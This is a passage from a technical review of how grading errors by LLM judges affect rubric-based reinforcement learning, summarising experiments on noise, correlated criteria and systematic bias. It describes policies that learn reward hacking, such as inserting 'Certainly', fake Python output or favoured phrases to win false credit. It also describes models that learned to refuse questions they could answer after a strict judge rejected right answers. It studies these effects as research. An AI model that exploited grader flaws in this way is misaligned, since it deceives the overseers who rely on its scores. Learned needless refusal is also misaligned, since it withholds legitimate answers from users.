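The same arithmetic applies to the criteria of a rubric. Suppose a response is graded on ten equally weighted criteria and the judge gets each verdict wrong 15% of the time. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the total score is 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, it is 0.22. The halo effect can cause errors to be correlated. For comparison, the scores of answers A and B in the bicarbonate example differ by 0.27.

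Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, analyze what correlation does when a rubric decides which of two responses is better. Each criterion votes, with an average lean $\mu$ toward the better response and noise of variance $\sigma^2$. For $m$ equally weighted criteria whose noise has correlation $\rho$, they show that

$$P(\text{wrong choice})\le\exp\left(-\frac{m\,\mu^2}{2\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)\rho]}\right)$$

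Without correlation, this upper limit shrinks exponentially as the rubric grows, but with correlation it levels off. Shen and colleagues' method splits broad criteria into narrower ones, and on one benchmark it increased the average rubric from 7.4 criteria to about 20. At a correlation of 0.3, that would raise the number of effectively independent criteria only from 2.5 to 3.0. Their noise term also includes disagreement between a criterion and people's overall preference, so the limit covers specification error as well as grading error.

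To correct this, they give correlated criteria less weight. They estimate the matrix $\Sigma$ of variances and covariances among criterion scores, which doesn't require human labels, and set the weights in proportion to $\Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. For example, if three criteria have equal variance, two of them are correlated at 0.8 and the third is independent, the weights are 0.75, 0.75 and 1. The correlated pair then has 60% of the total weight, instead of 67% under equal weighting.

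Shen and colleagues compared these weights with equal weights and with weights chosen by a language model. The first two rows show how often a rubric-based judge agreed with people on 10,200 pairs of answers. The last two show how models trained on rubric rewards scored on BiGGen Bench, a test of general abilities.

| Test | Equal weights | Weights chosen by a model | Correlation-adjusted weights |
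|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge | 71.2 | 72.6 | 73.7 |
| Llama-3.1-405B as judge | 68.2 | 69.7 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-4B after training | 81.3 | 80.6 | 82.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B after training | 68.6 | 68.0 | 71.1 |

The adjustment gains 1.5 to 2.7 points over equal weights in every row. But it also lowers the weight of two criteria when they are correlated because good answers meet both, and it ignores how important each criterion is. Shen and colleagues recommend it for open-ended tasks in which no single criterion dominates. The bicarbonate question isn't such a task, because a wrong dose can harm the patient whatever else the answer contains.

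### Noise in groups of nearly equal responses

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so advantages have the same overall size in every group whose scores differ at all, whether the differences come from quality or from grading errors.

Suppose all four responses in a group resemble answer B, which calculates the dose and recommends 150 mEq but doesn't explain why. Each deserves 0.73, so a perfect judge would give them all an advantage of zero. If the judge wrongly credits one of them with the explanation, that response gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58. The best answer in the original group earned only +1.30 for being better than the rest. The advantage from the error would be +1.73 however many points the criterion was worth, even 1 out of 100. In a group of sixteen such responses, the same error would produce an advantage of +3.87.

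Such errors are common even with a fairly good judge. If all sixteen responses in a group meet a criterion and the judge's false negative rate is 10%, at least one verdict is wrong in 81% of such groups.

In general, let $s_q$ be the standard deviation of true scores within a group and $s_n$ the standard deviation of the grading noise. If the two are independent, noise accounts for this share of the variance in the advantages:

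$$\frac{s_n^2}{s_q^2+s_n^2}$$

When grading error has a standard deviation of $s_n$ = 0.1, it accounts for 10% of the variance in reward if true scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, and 80% if they have one of 0.05. Responses to a prompt often become more alike during training, so the same judge can add more noise to the updates late in a run than at the start.

Random errors favor no particular response, and their effects tend to cancel over many groups. Their main harm is to make the updates less steady. They also make it harder to filter out uninformative groups, as some versions of GRPO do. DAPO, for instance, discards groups in which all responses have the same reward, as Gupta and Joshi note, but one wrong verdict is enough to keep such a group in the training data.

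Dr. GRPO, a variant that Shen and colleagues used for their training runs, doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The wrongly credited response would then get an advantage of 0.20, compared with 0.47 for the best answer in the original group, so the error counts for less than a real difference in quality. But small real differences also count for less.

### From one update to a whole training run

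Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random errors do to GRPO over a whole run. They treat every response as either good or bad and every reward as 1 or 0. Let $p$ be the share of bad responses that the policy writes for a given prompt. In the simplest version of their model, it changes over time as follows:

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2$$

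Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The judge gives a reward of 1 to a share $q=(1-n)-Jp$ of all responses, where $n$ is the false negative rate, so $\sigma(p)=\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. The equation follows in three steps:

1. Good responses earn an average reward of $1-n$ and bad ones earn $f$, the false positive rate. The difference is J, and after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, it becomes $J/\sigma(p)$.
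2. The update lowers the log-odds of a bad response in proportion to that difference times $p(1-p)$. The last factor is there because an update can compare good and bad responses only if the policy writes both.
3. A small change in the log-odds changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much, which is why this factor appears squared.

Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction. If J is positive, the share of bad responses, $p$, falls toward 0. If J is zero, $p$ does not change systematically. If J is negative, $p$ rises toward 1. The exception is when the policy never writes a good response to a prompt, in which case $p$ stays at 1 however the judge grades.

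Rad and colleagues conclude that noise with a positive J affects the rate of learning but not its eventual result, and estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of updates needed. But the slowdown also depends on $\sigma(p)$, and it grows as the policy improves. According to the equation, learning with a judge whose false positive and false negative rates are both 10% (J = 0.8) is 1.25 times slower than with a perfect judge when half of the responses are bad, and almost 4 times slower when only 1% are bad.

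The reason is again the division by the standard deviation. With a perfect judge, rewards become nearly identical once bad responses are rare, and dividing by their small standard deviation magnifies each remaining failure. False negatives, where the judge rejects good responses, keep the rewards spread out, so each real failure is magnified less. Late in training, the share of bad responses falls in proportion to $1/t^2$ without false negatives, but only in proportion to $1/t$ with them. Training with a noisy judge may therefore fix common mistakes well enough but remove rare ones far too slowly.

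With a KL penalty, noise affects the final result of training as well as its speed. The share $p$ settles where the penalty's pull toward the starting model balances the push from the reward. Noise weakens that push, so $p$ settles closer to its starting value. Suppose half of the initial responses are bad and the penalty is set so that $p$ would settle at 7% with a perfect judge. If the judge's false positive and false negative rates are 25% each, Rad and colleagues' equation for this balance gives about 18% instead, and further training under the same settings doesn't close the gap.

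The model assumes small updates and treats each prompt separately, although a real update on one prompt changes the policy's responses to others. It also reduces quality to a single yes-or-no reward, whereas each criterion in a rubric has its own J. With several criteria, the policy may reach a point where it can raise its expected score only by doing better on one criterion and worse on another. The effective weights then influence where training ends as well as how fast it gets there, even if every J is above zero.

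### Tests of the equation on programming problems

To check these predictions, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs, using 10,239 problems, eight responses per problem and no KL penalty. They used automated tests to get the true verdict on each program, then randomly flipped verdicts at chosen rates. They did five training runs at each setting, each lasting 1,410 updates. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

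| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The direction of change matched the sign of J throughout, but the noisy runs all ended below the clean one. With a J of 0.7, the model made 73% of the full gain, and with a J of 0.3, it made 40% or 23%. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that their runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would eventually reach the same level as the clean one, so that remains a prediction.

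The two runs with a J of 0.3 show that J alone doesn't determine how fast the model learns, because the model learned more when all the errors were false negatives. Rad and colleagues take this as support for their late-stage formulas, but under those formulas, learning is faster when there are no false negatives. The formulas also describe a policy that is nearly always right, and the policy in these runs was wrong about 87% of the time.

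The full equation puts the two kinds of error in the right order. At 87% bad responses, $J/\sigma(p)$ is 1.55 if all the errors are false negatives and 0.68 if they are all false positives. A judge that makes only false negatives gives few rewards, but all of them go to good programs. A judge that makes only false positives rewards every good program along with 70% of the many bad ones, so its rewards barely distinguish good programs from bad ones. When only 10% of responses are bad, the order reverses, with 0.68 for false negatives and 1.76 for false positives.

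Rad and colleagues advise developers to worry most about false positives. For random errors, this advice fits criteria that the policy rarely meets, but the equation implies that false negatives do more harm on criteria that it usually meets. A strict judge may therefore be a reasonable choice early in training but a poor one later, at least on criteria that the policy learns to meet most of the time.

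The equation predicts the size of the effect much less accurately when J is negative, and it underestimates the harm from a small negative J. For a policy that is wrong 87% of the time, it predicts that a judge with a J of −0.1 will push the policy in the wrong direction, with about one-fifteenth the strength of a perfect judge. Instead, the model lost almost all of its ability in the time it took a model trained with a perfect judge to gain 8 points. Rad and colleagues suggest that a declining policy writes longer responses, which hit the length limit and automatically score zero even if they were on the right track. That would add false negatives and lower J further.

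### Flipping whole groups or single verdicts

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested whether the effect of grading errors on training depends on which verdicts are wrong together. They used short Python problems, 374 for training and 90 for validation, each with three tests. The reward was mainly the share of tests a program passed, so it resembles a rubric with three equally weighted criteria. They flipped 10% of the test results in four different ways during training, then graded the trained models without flipping any. The table gives the scores at the end of training.

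| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No flips | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All tests for all responses to a problem | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test for all responses to a problem | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All three tests for one response | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Each result separately | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Before training, Qwen3 8B scored 0.487 and GLM4 9B scored 0.609, so all of these runs improved the models substantially. Flips that affected a whole group of responses did little harm, but flips that affected responses individually lowered scores by 2 to 5 points. Most noisy settings had only one or two runs, so the exact differences are uncertain, but the models' best scores during training differ in the same way between the two kinds of flips.

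All four kinds of flip have the same error rates and the same J of 0.8, but they affect comparisons within a group differently. If every result in a group flips, a reward of $r$ becomes $1-r$, and every advantage changes sign but keeps its size. When this happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is $(1-2p)$ times the correct one, because most groups keep the correct advantages and a few have them reversed. When results flip separately, almost every group contains some errors, which make its ranking of responses unreliable.

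In a further analysis, Plesner and colleagues let false positives and false negatives each affect a whole group independently. If only one type occurs, the results in the group become all passes or all fails, so the rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from that problem. At rates of 10% each, the advantages are correct in 81% of groups, zero in 18% and reversed in 1%. If all the results in a group flip together at the same rates, the advantages are correct in 90% of groups and reversed in 10%. The average advantage is the same in both cases, but it is less noisy when the two types of error occur independently. Swapping the false positive and false negative rates has no effect under this independent noise, so it can't be used to tell which type of error is worse.

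The paper's reassuring title rests mostly on flips of whole groups, the only kind that Plesner and colleagues tested at a full range of rates. Qwen3 8B stayed within 1 point of the clean run with up to 20% of groups flipped, lost 2 points at 30%, and lost much more from 40% upward. Even these results are imprecise. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The code also added no noise to one part of the reward, a penalty for responses without a properly marked block of code, so the policy could learn to format its answers correctly however noisy the test results were.

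A judge that grades responses one at a time is unlikely to invert the grades of a whole group. Its random errors are closer to the separate flips in the last row. If it misread a criterion the same way for every response, that would be closer to flipping one test for the whole group, which did less harm. But some correlation between errors within a group is realistic. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of checkers that compare answers with a key, in which failures had a correlation of 0.53 across eight responses to the same prompt. Part of that correlation may arise because some prompts are harder to grade.

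The variance formula suggests that flipping the results of all three tests of a response together should do more harm than flipping them separately, because shared errors don't average out. For a program that truly passes all or none of its tests, joint flips triple the variance of the reward compared with separate flips. GLM4 9B did worse under joint flips, as expected, but Qwen3 8B did slightly better. The experiment had only one or two runs per setting, too few to show whether joint flips do more harm.

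### Differences between models and training setups

In other experiments, some models tolerated more noise and others lost much more from it. Gupta and Joshi describe one by Lv and colleagues (2025), who trained models with PPO on mathematics problems and flipped the rewards for all responses to a randomly chosen share of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, rose from 4.8% to 72.0% with 40% of questions flipped, compared with 75.9% with none flipped. It learned nothing with 50% flipped, where J is zero. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, although J was still 0.4.

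With 40% of rewards flipped, J is only 0.2, yet Qwen2.5-7B made 95% of the gain it made with correct rewards. In the programming experiment by Rad and colleagues, a J of 0.3 left at most 40% of the gain. Part of the difference may come from how the rewards were flipped. If the rewards for all responses to a question are either flipped together or left alone, the comparisons between those responses are either completely reversed or preserved. The length of training may matter too, because a longer run gives a model that learns slowly more time to catch up.

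The choice of model and test could also explain some of it. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that the related model Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen MATH-500 problems before reinforcement learning. Given the first 60% of each problem, it completed the rest word for word or nearly so in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, according to figures in Gupta and Joshi. On newly generated calculation problems, the Qwen model improved steadily with correct rewards, but random or incorrect rewards brought at most small and unstable gains. If Qwen2.5-7B has also seen the MATH-500 problems, its score on them is weaker evidence of how well it can learn from noisy rewards.

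Memorization may not be the whole explanation. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) compared two families of models on mathematics and logic tasks and found that a model's tolerance of noisy rewards depends on how well it already handles the type of task. Correct rewards gave the best results throughout. A model that already writes sound medical answers may therefore tolerate grading errors that would make its training fail in a field it barely knows. Results from mathematics, where many models are strong, could make rubric training look safer than it is.

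The largest losses appear in *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), which flipped the reward of each response independently, with separate rates for false positives and false negatives. Its settings include rates of 0.1 and 0.2 (J = 0.7) and rates of 0.3 and 0.4 (J = 0.3). Gupta and Joshi put the loss from training on the noisy rewards at between 0.2 and 30.7 points across models and tasks. Because J was positive in these settings, the simple theory implies that all of the models should eventually have recovered.

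Three features of the setup help explain why they didn't. Training lasted for a fixed number of passes through the data, so slower learning meant a lower final score. Training also used a KL penalty, and with such a penalty, noise shifts the point where training settles. Finally, the runs left out GRPO's usual clipping rule, which limits the damage a wrong verdict can do. Restoring clipping in a short test improved the noisy run by about 6 points, so the lack of clipping accounts for some of the loss, but probably not for the largest losses.

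Rubric training usually includes clipping, but it shares the other two features. Mahmoud and colleagues, for instance, trained with a KL penalty, and every run has a limited budget because each update requires thousands of verdicts. Random grading errors are therefore likely to lower the final quality of a rubric-trained policy, even if a longer run without the penalty could in principle have recovered the lost quality.

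## How training amplifies systematic grading error

A policy can learn to exploit a systematic grading error. If a judge wrongly credits answers that have some feature, such as a friendly closing line, training makes that feature more common, and the judge then makes the same mistake more often. A bias too small to notice before training can therefore affect most of the policy's answers afterward.

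### How far a small bonus can move the policy

The usual training objective is the average reward minus a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. For each prompt, a known formula gives the policy that maximizes it, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, take as the starting point of their analysis:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

The optimal policy multiplies the starting model's probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Suppose that a share $p$ of the starting model's responses have some feature unrelated to quality, and that the judge gives those responses $b$ too much. Adding up the formula over responses with the feature and over those without it gives the feature's share $p^*$ under the optimal policy:

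$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}=\frac{p}{1-p}\;e^{b/\beta}$$

A grader might wrongly add 0.1, the weight of one of ten equal criteria, to the score of any response with a certain feature. If 5% of responses have that feature before training, the error raises the average score by only 0.005.

| KL penalty $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | Responses with the feature | Average false credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 5% | 0.005 |
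| 0.05 | 7.4 | 28% | 0.028 |
| 0.04 | 12 | 39% | 0.039 |
| 0.02 | 148 | 89% | 0.089 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 | 99.9% | 0.100 |

At a $\beta$ of 0.02, increasing the feature's share of responses from 5% to 89% raises the average reward by 0.084 and the KL penalty by 0.046, which is a net gain. The true score doesn't change here because the feature is unrelated to quality. If the feature also lowers the true score by $c$, the exponent becomes $(b-c)/\beta$, so training still spreads the feature whenever $c$ is smaller than the bonus $b$. With $c$ = 0.05 and the same $\beta$, the feature spreads to 39% of responses, and the judged score rises while the true score falls.

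These figures describe where training would end, and many runs stop earlier. GRPO can also move the policy further than the table shows, because it divides rewards by the group's standard deviation. In groups with a standard deviation of 0.25, a bonus of 0.1 counts as 0.4, so a $\beta$ of 0.04 acts roughly like one of 0.01. Without a KL penalty, nothing in the objective limits how far a feature spreads if it doesn't reduce quality.

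Unlike systematic error, noise that averages to zero leaves the optimal policy the same as with a perfect judge. The objective depends only on the average reward the judge would give each response, and that average equals the true score if the errors on every response cancel over repeated gradings. Random flips of yes-or-no verdicts don't cancel completely, because they multiply each criterion's weight by its J. When J is the same for all criteria, this is equivalent to raising the KL penalty from $\beta$ to $\beta/J$. The policy then stays closer to its starting point, but training doesn't make irrelevant features more common.

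*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) draws the same contrast for judges of program code. These judges tend to overrate clean structure, conventional names and descriptive comments, and to give too little weight to defects that appear only when the program runs. The paper describes this leniency as error in a consistent direction, which an optimizer can exploit. Leniency toward tidy-looking code affects GRPO's comparisons because some responses in a group look tidier than others.

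### Why more criteria don't remove a shared bias

Adding criteria to a rubric reduces the effect of independent random errors, which partly cancel in the total, but not the effect of a bias that affects all the criteria in the same direction. This follows from arithmetic, and none of the experiments below tests it directly.

Suppose a judge gets each verdict wrong 15% of the time, at random, and a confident tone raises its false positive rate by 10 percentage points on every criterion. If answers truly meet 30% of the criteria, the confident tone adds 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.07 in false credit, whether the rubric has ten criteria or forty. The standard deviation of the random error falls from about 0.11 with ten criteria to 0.06 with forty. Random error therefore hides the bias less when the rubric is longer, and the policy may learn to exploit it sooner. At a $\beta$ of 0.02, a bonus of 0.07 would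 raise the share of answers with a confident tone from 5% to 64%.

Splitting a rubric into more criteria does reduce the error from a bias that affects only one criterion. If the tone affects the grade on only one unmet criterion, the false credit is 0.01 with ten criteria and 0.0025 with forty.

### Errors built into an arithmetic checker

Egashira and colleagues tested different kinds of grading error on sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can compute the right answer, so they could track true accuracy and the checker's error rates throughout training. They trained two models for 500 updates with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Each update used 64 new problems with four responses to each, and each response received a reward of 1 or 0.

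They then added one type of error at a time to the checker. Random errors occurred at fixed rates. Systematic false negatives rejected right answers written in a particular format, and systematic false positives accepted either near misses or any answer containing a chosen word. The table shows the share of 500 new problems that the trained models solved per attempt. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B-Base solved 20.6% and OLMo3-7B solved 16.2%.

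| Error in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects right answers that don't use the marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
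| Accepts answers within 100% of the right one | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues sort the results into delay, plateau and collapse. Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly caused delay, meaning that the models learned more slowly but ended close to the model trained with a perfect checker. Qwen fit this pattern well, but OLMo finished training 13.5 points behind when the checker rejected half of its right answers at random. It is unknown whether a longer run would have closed that gap.

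The near-miss and "Certainly" errors caused accuracy to plateau. With the near-miss error, the false positive rate rose to almost 1 by about the fiftieth update. Nearly every response then earned the full reward, so the groups contained no differences in reward to learn from. Accuracy didn't fall, because the habits that produce a near miss also help to produce the right answer.

When the word was "python", accuracy collapsed. The models began to write lines of Python-like code, invent an output, and give that number as the answer. When the word was "Certainly", they opened with it and then did the sum in the usual way. The damage depends partly on the behavior that usually accompanies the word, because the policy learns that too.

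Given 16 attempts at each problem, the Qwen model trained with "Certainly" found the right answer at least once on 90.0% of problems, compared with 91.0% for the model trained without errors. It could still solve the problems, but less reliably. The model trained with "python" solved only 4.0% in 16 attempts, down from 86.2% before training.

The main pattern held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a larger model, OLMo3-32B, but it varied more with the starting model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, already trained to follow instructions, collapsed when the checker accepted near misses, except at the smallest tolerance tested, 0.01% of the right answer. Egashira and colleagues suggest that this model was already producing near misses, so it learned nothing from being rewarded for them.

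### Which triggers spread

To explain why some triggers cause collapse, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage. Let $S_t$ be the set of responses that contain trigger $t$, and $A^*(y)$ the advantage that response $y$ would have with a perfect checker. Then:

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y\in S_t}A^*(y)$$

A positive value means that responses with the trigger are better than average. In the bicarbonate example, the conditional advantage would be (1.30 + 0.56)/2 = 0.93 for a phrase found only in responses A and B, and −1.30 for a phrase found only in D.

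The researchers measured this quantity for three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of OLMo's responses before training. They then ran a separate training run for each of about 60 phrases, with a checker that accepted any answer containing the phrase. These four illustrate the results:

| Phrase accepted | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
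| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage tended to cause a plateau, whether common or rare at the start, because training on correct answers also made them more common. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to cause collapse. With "reason step by", for example, the model ended up repeating its instructions without answering. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear before they could do harm.

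The phrase "let me verify" didn't spread, even though the checker gave full reward to every response containing it and the formula for the optimal policy predicts that it would. A likely reason is that a false positive gives less advantage as the policy improves. A response with the phrase gets 0.8 more reward than the average ordinary response when 20% of ordinary responses are right, but only 0.1 more when 90% are right. A rare trigger therefore has to spread before the policy learns to solve the problems, and a negative conditional advantage works against it during that time.

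A model is also less likely to keep exploiting a trigger that works only some of the time. When "python" earned false credit in 80% of cases, training was much slower but didn't fully collapse. Qwen's accuracy fell, then began to recover after about 100 updates. At 50%, neither model exploited the word. A model that can solve most problems eventually gets more reward by solving them than by using an unreliable trigger. An inconsistent judge may therefore be safer in training than one that makes the same mistake every time.

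Grading errors can combine to have effects that none of them would have alone. In one test, the checker accepted any answer with "Certainly" but rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and stopped writing "Certainly", and its training was only delayed, whereas OLMo collapsed under the same rules.

### When a stricter checker does more harm

The near-miss checkers accepted wrong answers both above and below the right one. For a right answer of 80, a tolerance of 10% allows anything from 72 to 88. Egashira and colleagues then halved this range, so that the checker accepted near misses only above the right answer or only below it. This one-sided checker made fewer errors on the untrained model's responses, but training with it led to lower accuracy, especially for OLMo.

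This probably happened because the best number to aim for had changed. A model that often misses by a few units is most likely to land between 72 and 88 if it aims at 80, the correct answer. It is most likely to land between 80 and 88 if it aims at 84, so the narrower range rewards overestimation.

A judge could make a similar mistake on the criterion "recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours". A lenient judge might accept anything from 100 to 200 mEq. Another might accept 150 to 200 mEq and reject everything lower. The second judge makes fewer false positives, but it would favor higher doses, which the rubric is meant to guard against. Detecting this would require checking whether the wrong doses a judge accepts are mostly too high or mostly too low, because a count of wrong verdicts wouldn't show it.

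### Errors that carry over to new prompts

False negatives seem fairly harmless in the arithmetic experiments, even in an extreme test where the checker rejected every answer it identified as English. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both models then learned to do the sums because they could still give correct answers in a form the checker accepted.

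The outcome is worse when the judge rejects the right content itself and rewards an alternative. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. The 750 training questions included twelve that asked for the capital of a former state, such as an old empire, and that the model had answered correctly before training.

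The researchers set the verdicts on those twelve questions by hand and copied a strict judge's verdicts on the others. They then tested the trained model on other former states whose capitals it had known before training.

| Right answers rejected, out of 12 | New capitals refused by Llama | New capitals refused by Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Four wrong verdicts among 750 questions were enough to make Llama refuse most of the category. When the verdicts on the other questions were more lenient, rejecting all twelve right answers raised refusals from 5% to 90%. The models still named the capitals of present-day states, and they hadn't forgotten the others. When the researchers prevented models trained with strict judges from saying "I don't know", Llama gave the right capital in 95% of the cases it had refused.

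If a judge accepts fewer than half of the right answers to some kind of question, refusing those questions earns more reward on average than answering them. This helps explain why a partial bias in the judges led models to refuse most questions about former states. The four strict judges accepted 13% to 45% of right answers about former states and 54% to 92% about present-day ones. Models trained with these judges refused to name 53% to 98% of the former-state capitals they had known, while Llama refused at most 6% of the present-day ones. A majority vote of five judges didn't help, because the judges tended to reject the same answers.

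Other errors barely carried over to new questions. In one test, the grader accepted about 35% of wrong answers according to a fixed formula unrelated to the question's meaning. This resembles a judge that always gives the same verdict on a given text but makes mistakes without any recognizable pattern. After training, the grader accepted 83% to 85% of the model's wrong answers on the training questions, but only 35% to 36% on new ones, the rate expected by chance. The model had memorized which wrong answers the grader accepted for individual training questions. A preference for long answers, by contrast, carried over to new questions in all eight runs that tested it.

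An error, then, probably affects the policy's answers to new prompts only if it depends on something that many prompts or responses share, such as length, phrasing or subject. Yue and Vance didn't establish whether the same happens with open-ended answers. Their models were small, and a KL penalty of 0.2 kept them close to their starting point. The results also depend on the reward for refusing, since a rubric that gives no points for leaving something out creates less pressure to omit it.

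### From right-or-wrong answers to rubric scores

Egashira and colleagues leave rubric rewards to future work, so applying their results to rubrics requires some inference. The main difference is that a word that fools an answer checker earns the whole reward, while a word that fools a judge on one criterion earns only that criterion's share. In the bicarbonate rubric, "cautious" could earn at most 4 of the 15 points, or 0.27 of the total. If using the word led the policy to drop the calculation and the dose, it would lose 10 points to gain 4, and training would discourage the change.

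Complete collapse is therefore less likely when an error affects a single criterion, and a plateau on that criterion is more plausible. Once nearly every response earns the 4 points for containing "cautious", explaining the partial dose no longer increases the reward, but the policy can still improve on the other criteria. If one feature causes the judge to award points wrongly on most criteria, the rubric behaves more like the single yes-or-no reward in the arithmetic task, and collapse becomes more likely again.

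The formula for conditional advantage applies unchanged to rubric scores. Researchers could grade a sample of the untrained policy's responses with trusted verdicts and check whether responses with a suspected trigger score above or below average. They would need to know which triggers to look for, and nobody has shown which values of conditional advantage predict a plateau or a collapse under a rubric. Gupta and Joshi note that there is not yet a theory of exploitable errors under GRPO comparable to the one for random errors.

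Systematic errors, like random ones, have a larger effect under GRPO late in training, when the responses in a group deserve nearly the same score. But random errors tend to cancel over many groups, while a systematic error favors the same feature each time.

### Adding a known bias to rubric rewards

Wang and colleagues built an environment called CHERRL to study this process in rubric training. One judge scores the response against the rubric. A second judge checks only whether the response has a chosen feature. The training reward adds a bonus if it does:

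$$J_{\text{biased}}=J_{\text{unbiased}}+\alpha\,b_{\text{target}}$$

Here $b_{\text{target}}$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not, and $\alpha$ is the size of the bonus, normally 0.5. Because the two parts are separate, the researchers can see whether a rising reward comes from better answers or from the bonus. The first judge is "unbiased" only in the sense that its score doesn't include the added bonus, and it may have biases of its own. On responses from 24 training steps, its scores differed from those of two of the researchers by an average of 0.095 on a 0-to-1 scale.

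Wang and colleagues trained a Qwen3-4B policy with GRPO and used Qwen3.5-27B for both judges. They tested four features on both HealthBench and VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks: particular words, a rigid three-part format, a warm or friendly tone, and praise for the response itself. The favored wording was a closing such as "feel free to ask" on HealthBench and words like "empower" on VerInstruct.

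The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings. The exceptions were the friendly tone on VerInstruct and the format on HealthBench, where these features were rare. Wang and colleagues suggest that longer training might have changed this. Rarity can delay learning because GRPO compares responses only within a group, so the policy gets no signal about the bonus from groups where no response has the feature. In groups of sixteen, a feature that appears in 5% of responses turns up in 56% of groups, while one that appears in 0.1% turns up in fewer than 2%.

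The researchers count exploitation as starting at the first step when the bonus makes up a noticeable part of the average reward and a noticeable share of the highest-scoring responses contain the feature. They tried twelve combinations of thresholds and used the step that came up most often.

| Training data | Feature with a bonus | Onset, step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | friendly tone | 68 | 1.02 |
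| HealthBench | particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | three-part format | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

Some onsets are more precise than others. The onset of the three-part format ranges from 301 to 443, depending on the thresholds, while that of the friendly tone ranges from 68 to 79. These known onsets also let the researchers test an agent that looks for exploitation in training logs.

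### Why some biases take longer to exploit

Wang and colleagues explain the differences in timing by the odds ratio in the table. They took responses from the first 60 steps and counted a response as successful if the first judge scored it above 0.5. The ratio divides the odds of finding the feature in a successful response by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in successful responses. The ratio measures much the same thing as the sign of Egashira and colleagues' conditional advantage.

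On this account, a feature that often appears in good answers becomes more common as training reinforces those answers, so the policy starts earning the bonus for that feature early. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, so ordinary training discouraged it, and the policy took more than 450 steps to exploit the bonus for it.

The evidence for this is thin. It rests on six runs, and the rank correlation between onset and odds ratio is −0.83. A correlation at least that strong, in either direction, would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Wang and colleagues also repeated two settings with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 and concluded that the relationship holds at every bonus size. Their own figures contradict this:

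| Bonus | Particular words on HealthBench: odds ratio, onset | Three-part format on VerInstruct: odds ratio, onset |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.79, step 133 | 0.88, step 316 |
| 0.5 | 0.91, step 91 | 0.86, step 301 |
| 1.0 | 0.87, step 70 | 0.95, step 262 |

With bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, the feature with the lower odds ratio spread earlier, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. When the odds ratio covers only the first 30 steps, the feature with the lower ratio spread earlier at all three bonus sizes. The association with good answers may still matter, but other differences between the features clearly matter too.

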